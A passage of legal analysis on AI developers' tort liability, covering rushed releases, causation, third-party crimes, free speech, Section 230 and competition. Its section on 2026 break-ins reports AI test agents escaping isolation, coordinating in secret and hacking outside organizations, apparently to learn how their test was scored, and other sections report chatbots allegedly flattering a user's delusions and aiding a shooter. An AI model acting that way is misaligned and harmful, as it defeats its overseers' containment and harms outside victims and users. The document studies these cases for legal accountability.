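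One objection to strict liability is that claimants who don't have to prove carelessness will stop looking for it. Lawsuits have often exposed dangerous corporate behavior, and the publicity can deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make someone with a strong case pay for an investigation to benefit the public. He also expects lawyers to keep investigating, because proof of egregious conduct increases what juries award. The GPT-4o complaints support this prediction, since they describe the rushed launch in detail even though the strict liability claims in several of them do not depend on it.

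Ramakrishnan limits the doctrine to breach and leaves the claimant to prove causation separately. The doctrine might also help a little with causation. If the jury infers that the developer omitted a precaution that would have revealed the danger, it has already accepted that better testing would have found it. If the jury infers instead that the developer knew of the danger, no further test was needed to find it. The family would still have to show that the developer would have changed or withheld the model, and that this would have prevented the death.

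The European Union's new product liability directive adopts a similar idea, though for defects rather than carelessness. Courts must presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, but the developer can rebut the presumption.

### When a rival would have released a similar model

A developer may admit that testing would have made its model safer but argue that a rival's model would have caused the harm instead. The strength of this argument depends on exactly what the rival's model would have done.

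Suppose developer A skips testing its model for hacking ability, and on 1 June a criminal uses A's model to shut down a hospital's computers, costing the hospital $10 million. (Whether the criminal's own choice relieves A of liability is a separate question.) Developer B has an equally dangerous model, or soon will have one.

A's defense is strongest if B's model would have caused the same injury. That could be so if B had already released its model, and the criminal had an account and would have used it to attack the same hospital that day. Under a simple but-for test, A's carelessness would then not have caused the injury. A would need evidence about this particular criminal and about how B's model would have answered his requests. Similar scores on a hacking benchmark would not be enough.

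The defense is much weaker if B's model would have caused a similar injury later. Suppose B would have released its model in September, and the criminal would have attacked the same hospital then. The June attack still would not have happened without A's carelessness. If a patient died in that attack, A cannot defend itself by arguing that the patient would have died three months later, because causing a death always means making it happen sooner.

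The later attack could still reduce the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed an electric company's live wire and died. New Hampshire's highest court reasoned that if the fall would have killed or crippled him anyway, the company owed damages only for the additional loss the current caused. A could argue that it only brought the hospital's $10 million loss forward by three months. But the boy had almost no chance of escape once he was falling, whereas the hospital might have repaired its software by September, or the police might have caught the criminal.

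When developers say that others will soon have models with the same capabilities, they often mean that the public would have faced the same risk anyway. This is a poor argument about causation. Suppose developer A's model leads to attacks on 10 of the country's 5,000 hospitals, and if A had tested properly, developer B's model would have led to attacks on 10 hospitals chosen at random. The chance that B's model would have harmed any particular victim of A's is 10 in 5,000, or 0.2%. Each of the 10 hospitals can therefore show that it would almost certainly have escaped attack without A's carelessness, even though the total number of attacks would have been the same.

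This argument belongs under breach, where a court compares the cost of testing with the total harm that testing would avert. It is relevant to causation only if some hospitals are so badly protected that almost any attacker would have chosen them, because A would then have evidence that this hospital would have suffered the same injury anyway.

All these versions of the defense take B's conduct as fixed. But if A had tested for another month, B might have felt less pressure and tested longer too. A court that considers what would have happened if A had been careful should also ask how B would have responded, especially if B rushed its release because of A's.

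### Two causes that are each enough

The but-for test fails when two careless acts are each enough to cause the harm. Suppose the criminal uses A's and B's models to write two programs, one with each, and runs both at once. Either program alone would have shut down the hospital. Each developer could say that the shutdown would have happened even without its carelessness, because the other developer's model was enough to cause it.

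Courts generally don't let a defendant escape liability because someone else's negligence would have caused the same harm on its own. Open Casebook's *Causation* explains that too much negligence should not result in no liability. Under section 27 of the *Restatement (Third)*, when several acts occur and each alone would have caused the physical harm at the same time, each is a cause. Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* traces the rule to *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case in which a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. It adds that people sometimes explain the result by calling each fire a "substantial factor", a phrase that has caused confusion with a different rule about exposure to toxic substances.

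Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as clearly adopting the *Anderson* approach, including for two wrongful causes. Sebok explains in *Damages* that a newer part of the *Restatement*, rather than section 27, determines how much each defendant pays. When two wrongful acts cause the same harm simultaneously, both wrongdoers are liable for all or part of the damages. The newer part treats the combination of a wrongful act and an innocent one separately, so it may matter whether B also released its model carelessly.

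The rule works well when two programs attack at the same time, but less well when the criminal used only A's model and could have used B's, because only one model contributed to the harm. Even so, courts generally don't excuse an arsonist because another arsonist was ready to burn the same house. A hospital could similarly argue that A's model did the damage and B's was merely available. This argument would weaken A's defense even in its strongest version, where B's model would have caused the same injury on the same day.

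A model that B had not yet released is an even weaker excuse, because Section 27 applies only to acts that occurred.

### When one racer pays for another's accident

A victim might also want to sue a developer whose own model did not harm him, on the grounds that it was racing the company whose model did. Courts have accepted this argument for street races, as in *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (Herrmann, 1968). Two teenage colleagues driving to work near Wilmington, Delaware, came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles per hour, more than twice the speed limit. One of them, Robert Race, lost control and slid into a car carrying Cecil Rogers and his daughter. The other, Ronald Bierczynski, stayed in his lane and stopped about 35 feet from the collision without hitting anyone.

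The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a verdict against both drivers. They denied racing, but the court did not require a formal race. The jury could infer from the way they drove that they were competing deliberately, or that Bierczynski had kept up his speed to stop Race, the other driver, from passing. Anyone who takes part in a street race is liable for the injuries it causes to others, because he has "induced and encouraged" the other driver's wrongdoing.

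This rule is part of a wider one about concerted action, in section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. One person is liable for harm that another's wrongdoing causes if he:

- acts wrongfully in concert with the other person, or as part of a common plan
- knows that the other person is breaching a duty, and gives substantial assistance or encouragement
- gives substantial assistance in causing the harm, and also breaches his own duty to the victim.

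The participants need only a tacit understanding, not an express agreement. This seems to fit a release race, because two developers can each speed up in response to the other, as the two drivers did.

Competing to release a product first is ordinary business, unlike street racing, which is careless in itself. A developer that tests its model properly and announces a launch date has done nothing wrong, even if the announcement frightens a rival into cutting its tests. If OpenAI hurried because Google was about to unveil Gemini, as the GPT-4o families say, that would not make Google responsible for OpenAI's choice.

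Both developers may cut their tests without either encouraging the other. In the earlier example, A and B each gained 20 by cutting tests whether or not the other did, so B's decision to cut gave A no additional reason to do the same. The pressure came from the prize for being first, and A would have faced it even if B had been careful. With different payoffs, one developer's haste could give the other more reason to hurry, but a claimant would need evidence of this, such as messages in which executives decided to shorten tests because a rival had done so. Even this might show only that A reacted to B, not that they had a common plan.

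California law is particularly unhelpful to a concerted-action theory. In *Sindell*, the plaintiff alleged that drug companies had relied on each other's inadequate tests and copied each other's marketing. Mosk held that this was parallel conduct, which is common in any industry, and that treating it as concerted action could make almost any manufacturer liable for its competitors' defective products. He distinguished a California case that had held a drag racer liable, noting that the earlier cases mostly involved a few people who harmed a single victim within a short time. He also doubted that companies could encourage each other to fail to do something, which would include skipping a test.

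Even earlier, the California Supreme Court thought that courts were straining the idea of concerted action when they used it to hold both drivers in a race liable (*Summers v. Tice*, Carter 1948).

Concerted action fits a developer's partner better than its rival. Ramakrishnan notes that the claimants in the suit over Suzanne Adams's death allege that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If they prove this, and that Microsoft knew the release was a breach of duty, they could argue that its approval was substantial assistance. The allegation also helps them show but-for causation if Microsoft had the power to stop the release.

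### When nobody can identify the model

*Summers* is better known for a different rule. On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Tice and Simonson both carelessly fired at a bird in Summers's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Under the ordinary test, Summers would have lost against each of them, because neither was more likely than the other to have hit him.

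Carter shifted the burden of proof to the two hunters. Both had been negligent toward Summers, and it would have been unfair for both to escape liability because he could not prove which one had injured him. Under this rule, which lawyers call alternative liability, each hunter would be liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he had not caused it.

The rule was harder to apply in *Sindell*. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell later developed a tumor. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. Only five were involved in the appeal, and Mosk thought it would be unfair to apply *Summers* unchanged because the company responsible might not be among them.

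The court instead adopted market-share liability, by four votes to three. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the doses in question. A company that sold 20% of the DES would pay 20% of each successful claim, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even though it had very probably not injured the claimant.

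The GPT-4o families do not need the rule in *Summers* or *Sindell*, because the chat logs show which company's chatbot their relatives used. The families have difficulty proving what better testing would have changed. Neither case helps with that, because the claimants in both knew what had injured them but not who was responsible.

Cyberattacks are more likely to make it hard to identify the model involved, because investigators may find malicious code on a hospital's servers without knowing which model wrote it. Ramakrishnan explains that the problem is worse when developers release a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately.

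Suppose investigators narrow the source of the code to two models. If both developers carelessly skipped their hacking tests, the hospital could invoke *Summers*, and each developer would have to prove that its model was not responsible. If only one developer was careless, the rule would not apply, because *Summers* shifts the burden of proof to wrongdoers. If the code could have come from a dozen models and the hospital sued the developers of only two, it would face the same objection as Sindell did.

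Market-share liability fits AI badly because models are not interchangeable. Every company made the drug DES from the same formula, so a company that sold twice as much probably did about twice as much harm. But suppose three AI models have 60%, 30% and 10% of all downloads, and the smallest has no safeguards and is responsible for most of the attacks. Market-share liability would reward its developer for doing the least to make its model safe, because that developer would pay only 10% of the damages and the developers of the two safer models would pay the other 90%.

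The closest parallel to the DES cases is a single open-weight model that many companies run on their own servers. The copies are identical, and a victim may not know which company's copy the attacker used. But the victim would know who developed the model and could sue that developer without relying on market-share liability, so the rule would matter mainly in suits against the hosting companies.

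Mosk also rejected a theory of industry-wide liability, which at first looks more promising for AI. It came from *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal case in New York about 13 children injured by blasting caps. The six defendants made up almost the entire American industry and had handed some of their safety work to a trade association. The court reasoned that the defendants jointly controlled the risk. If the children proved that one of the six had made the caps, all six would have to disprove causation.

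Mosk thought an industry of 200 drug companies was too large for this theory, and that it would be unfair to blame companies for following standards that the government had largely set. Those objections are weaker for AI, because there are few frontier developers and governments have set fewer of their testing standards. But if joint safety work made developers liable for each other's accidents, they would have a reason to stop it. The theory also applies only when plaintiffs cannot identify the product that caused the harm, and the families suing over ChatGPT can.

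Open release makes it harder for victims to prove whose model harmed them, which gives a developer some reason to prefer it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can partly correct this incentive, because a jury may find that releasing the weights was itself careless. He adds that strict liability would not correct it, because the developer's care in choosing how to release the model would not matter. But the correction under negligence law depends on victims identifying the model, so a developer that expects them to fail has little reason to worry about what a jury would think.

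## Harm done by users, criminals and the AI system itself

In the hospital example, developer A can argue that the criminal alone should pay for the damage because he chose to attack. Whether that argument works depends on proximate cause, which limits a developer's liability to the kinds of harm that made its conduct risky.

The *Restatement (Third)* illustrates this limit with a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's nine-year-old daughter. She drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe. She would not have been hurt if he had kept the gun, but handing it to her was careless because it might go off, not because it was heavy.

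Proximate cause matters a great deal when a claimant says that a developer should have held a model back. Suppose proper tests would have shown that a model helps people plan violence, and the developer would then have postponed the release by six months. Careful testing would have prevented every harm the model caused in those six months, including the poisoning of a family who followed its recipe. The family would still lose, because food poisoning was not one of the risks that made the release careless. Someone shot by a user who had planned the attack with the model would have a much better claim.

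### When another person's crime cuts off liability

Older courts often did not hold a careless defendant liable if someone else's crime then led to the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railroad spilled gasoline in a Louisville street and a man lit it with a match. Kentucky's highest court thought the railroad would be liable if he had been careless with the match, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Lawyers call a later act that ends the defendant's responsibility a superseding cause.

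The *Restatement (Third)* drops this special treatment of deliberate acts. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes it possible. Under section 34, a defendant whose carelessness combined with an independent act is liable for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. A defendant can therefore still be liable for harm from a foreseeable crime if it made the crime more likely. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk may have to pay when a thief uses one. But a taxi driver who speeds and so reaches a corner just as a robber starts shooting is not liable for his passenger's wound, because speeding does not make robberies more likely.

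California's best-known case on liability for harm done by others, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), involved a race. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chased him along the freeway at up to 80 miles per hour and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it could not be responsible for how its listeners drove, but the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it because the contest had foreseeably encouraged them to drive dangerously.

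The teenagers were reckless, but they did not mean to kill anyone. Judges and juries are more reluctant to call a murder foreseeable. Florida's Supreme Court still allowed a claim against the seller in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), where a store had sold a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. The court held that a seller who knows a buyer is intoxicated can be liable to the person the buyer shoots.

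The European Union's new product liability directive is simpler for victims. If a defective product and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Tiru Chabba, who worked for the university's food contractor, and Robert Morales, the campus dining director. Police accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student, of the shooting. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial in October 2026.

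Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May 2026. Her complaint alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months, about his loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. It says ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs, explained how to operate them, and told him how many deaths usually bring national news coverage and when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that on the day of the attack he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university, and that ChatGPT answered without the conversation being sent to a human reviewer. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that state authorities had disclosed some of these exchanges before Joshi sued.

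Survivors have sued too. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* also names Altman as a defendant, and *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported Reese Gourley's suit in August.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these claims in several motions, which Law360, a legal news service, has reported:

- In one woman's suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 28 September).
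- Against three suits, it argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), 21 October).
- After the claimants amended their claims, it argued that the law still does not recognize them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November).

No ruling on these motions appears to be public.

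### How specific foresight has to be

OpenAI says it could not foresee this shooting, while Joshi says the company could foresee that a user would do something like it. These claims can both be true. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 50 million will use it to plan a killing, the developer should expect about ten such users, even though the chance that any particular user is one of them is negligible.

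The kind of foresight the law requires depends on what the developer allegedly did wrong. If it released a model without testing whether the model helps people plan violence, general foresight should be enough, because the tests would have protected against all ten. Similarly, K-Mart did not need to know whom its customer would shoot.

A claim that OpenAI should have called the police is much harder to establish. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused in 1991 to impose a similar duty on psychiatrists. False alarms are also a practical problem. If ten of about 500 million users are dangerous, an automatic system that catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others produces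 about 50,000 false alarms. Reporting all of those people to the police would be very harmful. Refusing to answer their next few questions would harm them far less, so OpenAI's objections to a duty to warn are weaker when applied to better safeguards inside the chatbot.

The parties will also dispute what OpenAI knew about Ikner. Joshi alleges that Ikner's conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack. But apparently no human read them, whereas a K-Mart clerk had dealt with the drunk customer in person. Courts have not settled whether a company knows whatever its model has processed. The Tumbler Ridge suits do not raise this question in quite the same way, because OpenAI's staff had flagged the killer's account internally.

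Claimants can also cite the earlier case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika chatbot about his plan, and it had called the plan wise. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reports that the judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, though Krook wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace. After that sentence, a chatbot company would struggle to argue that nobody had foreseen a chatbot encouraging a user to commit a crime. The case is better evidence about encouragement than about factual answers, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged the Florida gunman.

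### Whether haste had anything to do with the shooting

Joshi's complaint alleges that OpenAI rushed its models out, partly under pressure from Microsoft, but much of its evidence concerns releases that came too late to have caused the shooting on 17 April 2025. Joshi says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had less time to examine o3 and o4-mini than their predecessors. OpenAI released those two models the day before the shooting, and Ikner's conversations went back months. The complaint also relies on the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released about a week after the shooting. This evidence may still show how OpenAI treated testing that spring.

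The allegation that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings in 2024 about its sycophantic and manipulative style is more useful to her. The claimants would have to show that Ikner was using GPT-4o and that the tests OpenAI skipped would have revealed how the model would respond to someone like him.

The claimants also have to show which of ChatGPT's answers contributed to the harm. According to the complaint, the gunman's shotgun failed to fire and he used a handgun instead, so ChatGPT's instructions for the shotgun injured nobody. OpenAI says the information was widely available on the internet. If he could have quickly found out elsewhere when the student union was busy, ChatGPT's answer to that question added little to the danger, and the claimants will do better to rely on the months of conversation that they say emboldened him.

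### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Suzanne Adams's death raises a different problem, because ChatGPT allegedly gave her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who lived with her in Connecticut, his reason for killing her. Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that, in conversations quoted in the suits, ChatGPT told him his mother's printer was a surveillance device when she was upset that he had switched it off. He came to believe that she had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. According to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts* (the title has the wrong state), he asked for a clinical evaluation, and ChatGPT put his risk of delusion near zero.

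First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 11 December 2025. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December.

If these allegations are true, Soelberg's crime depended on ChatGPT much more than an ordinary criminal's would. Someone who asks for information about guns has usually already decided that he wants it, and perhaps why. Soelberg, who allegedly would not have feared his mother without the chatbot, is closer to the teenagers in *Weirum*, who sped because the radio station had given them a reason to.

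OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen a murder. Flattering a user for months might foreseeably make him dependent or worsen his illness, but few such users attack anyone. The result may depend on how broadly the court describes the risk. If skipping tests for sycophancy was careless because the model might confirm a disturbed person's delusions, violence against someone who features in them seems to be within the risk. If it was careless only because the model might harm users, Adams's death is outside the risk. Judge Seeborg touched on this distinction when he let both suits continue.

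The bank's case has the closer link to a release race, because Soelberg used GPT-4o. LifeSiteNews' *ChatGPT blamed in lawsuit after son killed his mother, himself* reports the bank's allegation that some members of the safety team had called the model too sycophantic. If internal documents confirm this, they will show that staff had raised concerns about the same trait that allegedly fed Soelberg's delusions. But his conversations from the days before the killing were missing when the suits began, and Legal Newsline reported that lawyers were still seeking them. Without them, it will be hard to tell whether ChatGPT was still confirming his fears or had started to question them.

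Soelberg's estate also faces the objection that courts are reluctant to compensate people for the consequences of their own serious crimes. Its lawyers would presumably answer that he was too deluded to be blamed, and that the estate is suing over his suicide.

Another suit combines features of the Adams and Florida cases. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

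### Factual information as protected speech

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, which restricts government interference with speech, protects ChatGPT's answers. The amendment can apply to a private lawsuit because a court order to pay damages is an act of government. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which the free-speech group FIRE offered in *Garcia*, noted that civil liability can threaten speech as regulation does. The *Garcia* court refused to allow an early appeal on 15 July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

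Some older cases help OpenAI. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court in California held that the publisher was not liable, partly because a duty to check every fact would discourage publishing. OpenAI could argue that an answer about a building's busiest hours is the same sort of information and, unlike the encyclopedia's, was true.

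But the encyclopedia's publisher had not written it, whereas OpenAI's model generates its answers. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too.

The claimants' strongest precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a contract killer followed a published murder manual. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the victims' families from suing the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. Nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted a mass shooting, so *Rice* does not show that carelessness is enough to overcome a First Amendment defense.

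In *Weirum*, a negligence case, the California Supreme Court briefly rejected a First Amendment defense, reasoning that a speaker can be liable for physical injury even if words caused it. California courts later limited this rule to speech that urges people toward dangerous conduct, and refused to hold a television network or a record company liable for what audiences did afterwards.

*Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that Joshi has told the court the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. That position is strongest for claims about something other than ChatGPT's answers, such as shortened tests or the absence of human review, and weakest for claims about the bare facts that ChatGPT supplied. A court could sensibly dismiss the claims about those facts and keep the rest, though the claimants would still have to prove that ChatGPT's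 words contributed to the shooting.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online platforms by barring anyone from treating a provider of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a threat on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network.

Section 230 immunity does not cover information that the company helped to create or develop. In the complaint, Joshi anticipates this defense (misprinted as section 203) and argues that ChatGPT holds conversations and performs analysis rather than passively storing what others have posted.

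OpenAI could argue that its model learned everything from other people's writing and responds to what users type. This argument seems weak, because a newspaper columnist also learned from other people's writing and her columns are still her own. OpenAI would have a better case if ChatGPT had only quoted a university web page about the student union. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect text an AI system generates, but his remark was not a ruling.

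Claimants can also challenge the design of a service instead of its content. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes how lawyers suing Meta and YouTube in California blamed features that they said addicted young users. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. Section 230 did not apply because the claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

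### Break-ins that no human ordered

In each of the cases so far, a human used a gun or knife to cause the harm. In July 2026, however, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into a company that no human had told them to attack.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly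 to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

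### What the victims could claim

A victim could sue for negligence or under laws about interference with computers. Each claim requires different conduct and different damage.

| Claim | What the developer must have done | What the victim must have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | failed to take reasonable care in containing its agents | usually damage to property |
| Trespass to chattels | intentionally interfered with the victim's equipment | in California, harm to the equipment or its working |
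| Federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | most often, at least $5,000 within a year |
| California Penal Code section 502 | knowingly accessed a computer without permission | any damage or loss, including the cost of checking for changes |

Trespass to chattels protects movable property such as servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six emails to as many as 35,000 of Intel's workers. The California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass, because the emails had not damaged the company's computers or slowed them down. If an AI agent only copied a few files, the harm to the machines would probably also be too small to support a claim.

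Damage is easier to show under the two computer statutes, because the cost of investigating a break-in counts, but intent is difficult to show. OpenAI started the test deliberately, but nothing in METR's findings suggests that anyone at the company wanted to attack Hugging Face. Courts can often hold an employer responsible when an employee breaks into a rival's computers to help the employer. But an AI system is not a legal person or an employee, and courts have no settled rule for attributing its purposes to the company that runs it. The federal act also bars civil suits under it for negligent software design, so a claimant could not avoid the need to show intent by arguing that the agents were badly designed.

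Negligence does not require intent. If a hacking agent broke into someone's system during testing, proximate cause would be easy to prove, because that risk is the reason the developer has to contain the agent. Damage would be harder to establish, because the cost of investigating a break-in may be only pure economic loss, which negligence law often does not compensate.

People whose information is stored on an attacked system may be able to claim even less. Suppose an agent gets into a Medicare portal and views patients' records without changing or publishing them. The patients may reasonably feel that their privacy was invaded, but many courts would ask what they had lost, and federal courts would require a concrete injury before hearing the case.

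There appears to be no public suit for damages by Hugging Face or any of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered. Others have cited the break-in. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Florida's attorney general relied on it when he asked a court in September to restrict OpenAI's training of new models.

### California's AB 316

A developer might also argue that nobody is to blame when an AI system acts unpredictably. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this situation a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Krook applies the idea to AI agents that commit crimes. The agent cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person, and the developer and the user may have been unable to predict what it would do.

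California has closed part of this gap for civil suits. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. The defendant may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under California law, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents had acted autonomously.

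The act does not itself make the developer liable, because the claimant must still prove every element of the claim. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and can use it to make much of the argument that the act forbids. OpenAI could not say "the agents did it", but it could argue that no careful developer would have foreseen hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on an outside company.

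That defense would be hard to win. A claimant does not have to show that OpenAI could foresee the message board or the choice of victim. Developers had known for years that models sometimes look for ways to score well on a test without doing the task, and these models were being tested on hacking. An attack on an outside computer was therefore a foreseeable result of poor containment. After the disclosures of July 2026, any developer would find it even harder to claim surprise.

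AB 316 matters less when a human commits the crime, because it expressly allows evidence about other people's fault. OpenAI argues in the Florida cases that the gunman was responsible.

### Whether a release race causes harm during testing

These break-ins all happened during tests, not after a premature release. Some happened during the kind of test that developers in a release race allegedly skip. More testing would have given agents more opportunities to escape.

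A race could still have contributed, because a company that wants results before a launch date may run hundreds of agents at once or start before anyone has checked that the test environment is closed. A claimant would need evidence of this, such as a message in which a manager cut short a security review to keep to a schedule. METR's findings describe what the agents did and are not evidence that a deadline was to blame. The misconfigured tests at Anthropic could equally be a mistake that a company with no competitors would have made.

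The delay in noticing these incidents may be more revealing. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim announced it. Anthropic disclosed its incidents about three months after the earliest one. Closer monitoring would have slowed the work somewhat. If executives rejected it for that reason, a claimant could argue that the pressure to release first made the testing itself careless.

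The Hand formula can account for this risk without discouraging tests. In the earlier example, four weeks of testing averted $40 million of expected harm. Suppose the tests also carry a 1% chance of a break-in that costs other companies $100 million, which is $1 million in expected harm. The tests are still clearly worth running. But suppose better containment costs $300,000 and halves the chance of a break-in. It then averts $500,000 of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

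In practice, developers that test their models may face more liability than those that don't. A break-in during a test has an identifiable victim, a date and detailed logs of what the agents did. When a developer skips a test and the model injures someone a year later, the victim has to reconstruct what the test would have found. A company that cared only about lawsuits might decide to save money by running fewer dangerous tests. This is another reason to relax the proof of causation for people injured after a developer skips a test.

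## Harm to rivals and the privilege to compete

A rushed release can also hurt the developer's competitors, who can afford a lawsuit more easily than most victims can. Suppose developers A and B finish similar models on the same day. A tests for one week and releases on 1 May. B tests for four weeks and releases on 22 May. B may then suffer four injuries:

- Lost customers: 200,000 people sign up for A's model in those three weeks, some of them B's existing subscribers.
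- Pressure to cut its own tests: B's executives consider giving their next model only a week as well.
- Lost trust: in July, A's model causes an accident at a hospital. Other hospitals stop buying from any developer, and the legislature passes a safety rule that costs B $10 million a year.
- Damaged systems: while A is testing its next model, its agents break into B's computers and ruin a training run.

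No developer appears to have sued another for testing too little. If B sued A, American courts would probably compensate B for little beyond the damaged systems, unless A had lied about its testing.

### The privilege to compete

In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, an English case from about 1707, a man fired guns to scare wild ducks away from his neighbor's pond, where the neighbor trapped them to sell. Chief Justice Holt held the man liable, but reasoned that luring the ducks to his own trapping pond would have been lawful.

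Judge Posner cited this case in *Speakers of Sport v. ProServ* (1999). A sports agency had lost the baseball player Iván Rodríguez to a competitor, which promised him at least $2 million in endorsements and then failed to deliver. Rodríguez had been free to leave the first agency at any time. Posner ruled against the first agency, writing that "competition is not a tort" and that it provides a defense.

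Lawyers call this defense the privilege to compete. It means that taking a rival's customers by lawful means is not a tort, however much the rival loses. Section 768 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims* quotes, covers customers who have not yet signed a contract and customers who can end their contract at will. A company may take them from a competitor if:

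- the two companies compete for that business
- it does not use wrongful means
- it does not create or continue an unlawful restraint of trade
- it acts at least partly to advance its own interest in competing.

Posner used gas stations to illustrate the difference between business stealing and real damage, in an example quoted in *Competition Wrongs* (Cornell 2020). A new gas station that takes revenue from the one opposite does not make society poorer, but destroying the competitor's pumps would. B's lost customers are like the revenue, and its ruined training run is like the pumps.

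Chatbot subscriptions that customers can cancel every month fall within section 768. The privilege would not protect A if it persuaded a hospital to break a three-year contract with B, but an early release mostly attracts customers who are not bound by a fixed-term contract.

The requirement that a company act partly to compete reflects the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909). Edward Tuttle, a barber, claimed that Cassius Buck, a wealthy banker, had opened a rival barber shop, hired a barber to run it and used his influence to draw customers away, solely to ruin him. Justice Elliott wrote that winning customers with lower prices is generally fair, but that a man commits a tort if he opens a shop at a loss only to drive out a competitor and intends to close it afterward. Elliott thought Tuttle had not alleged enough, because Buck might simply have been running a successful barber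 shop, but most of his colleagues disagreed and Tuttle kept his verdict.

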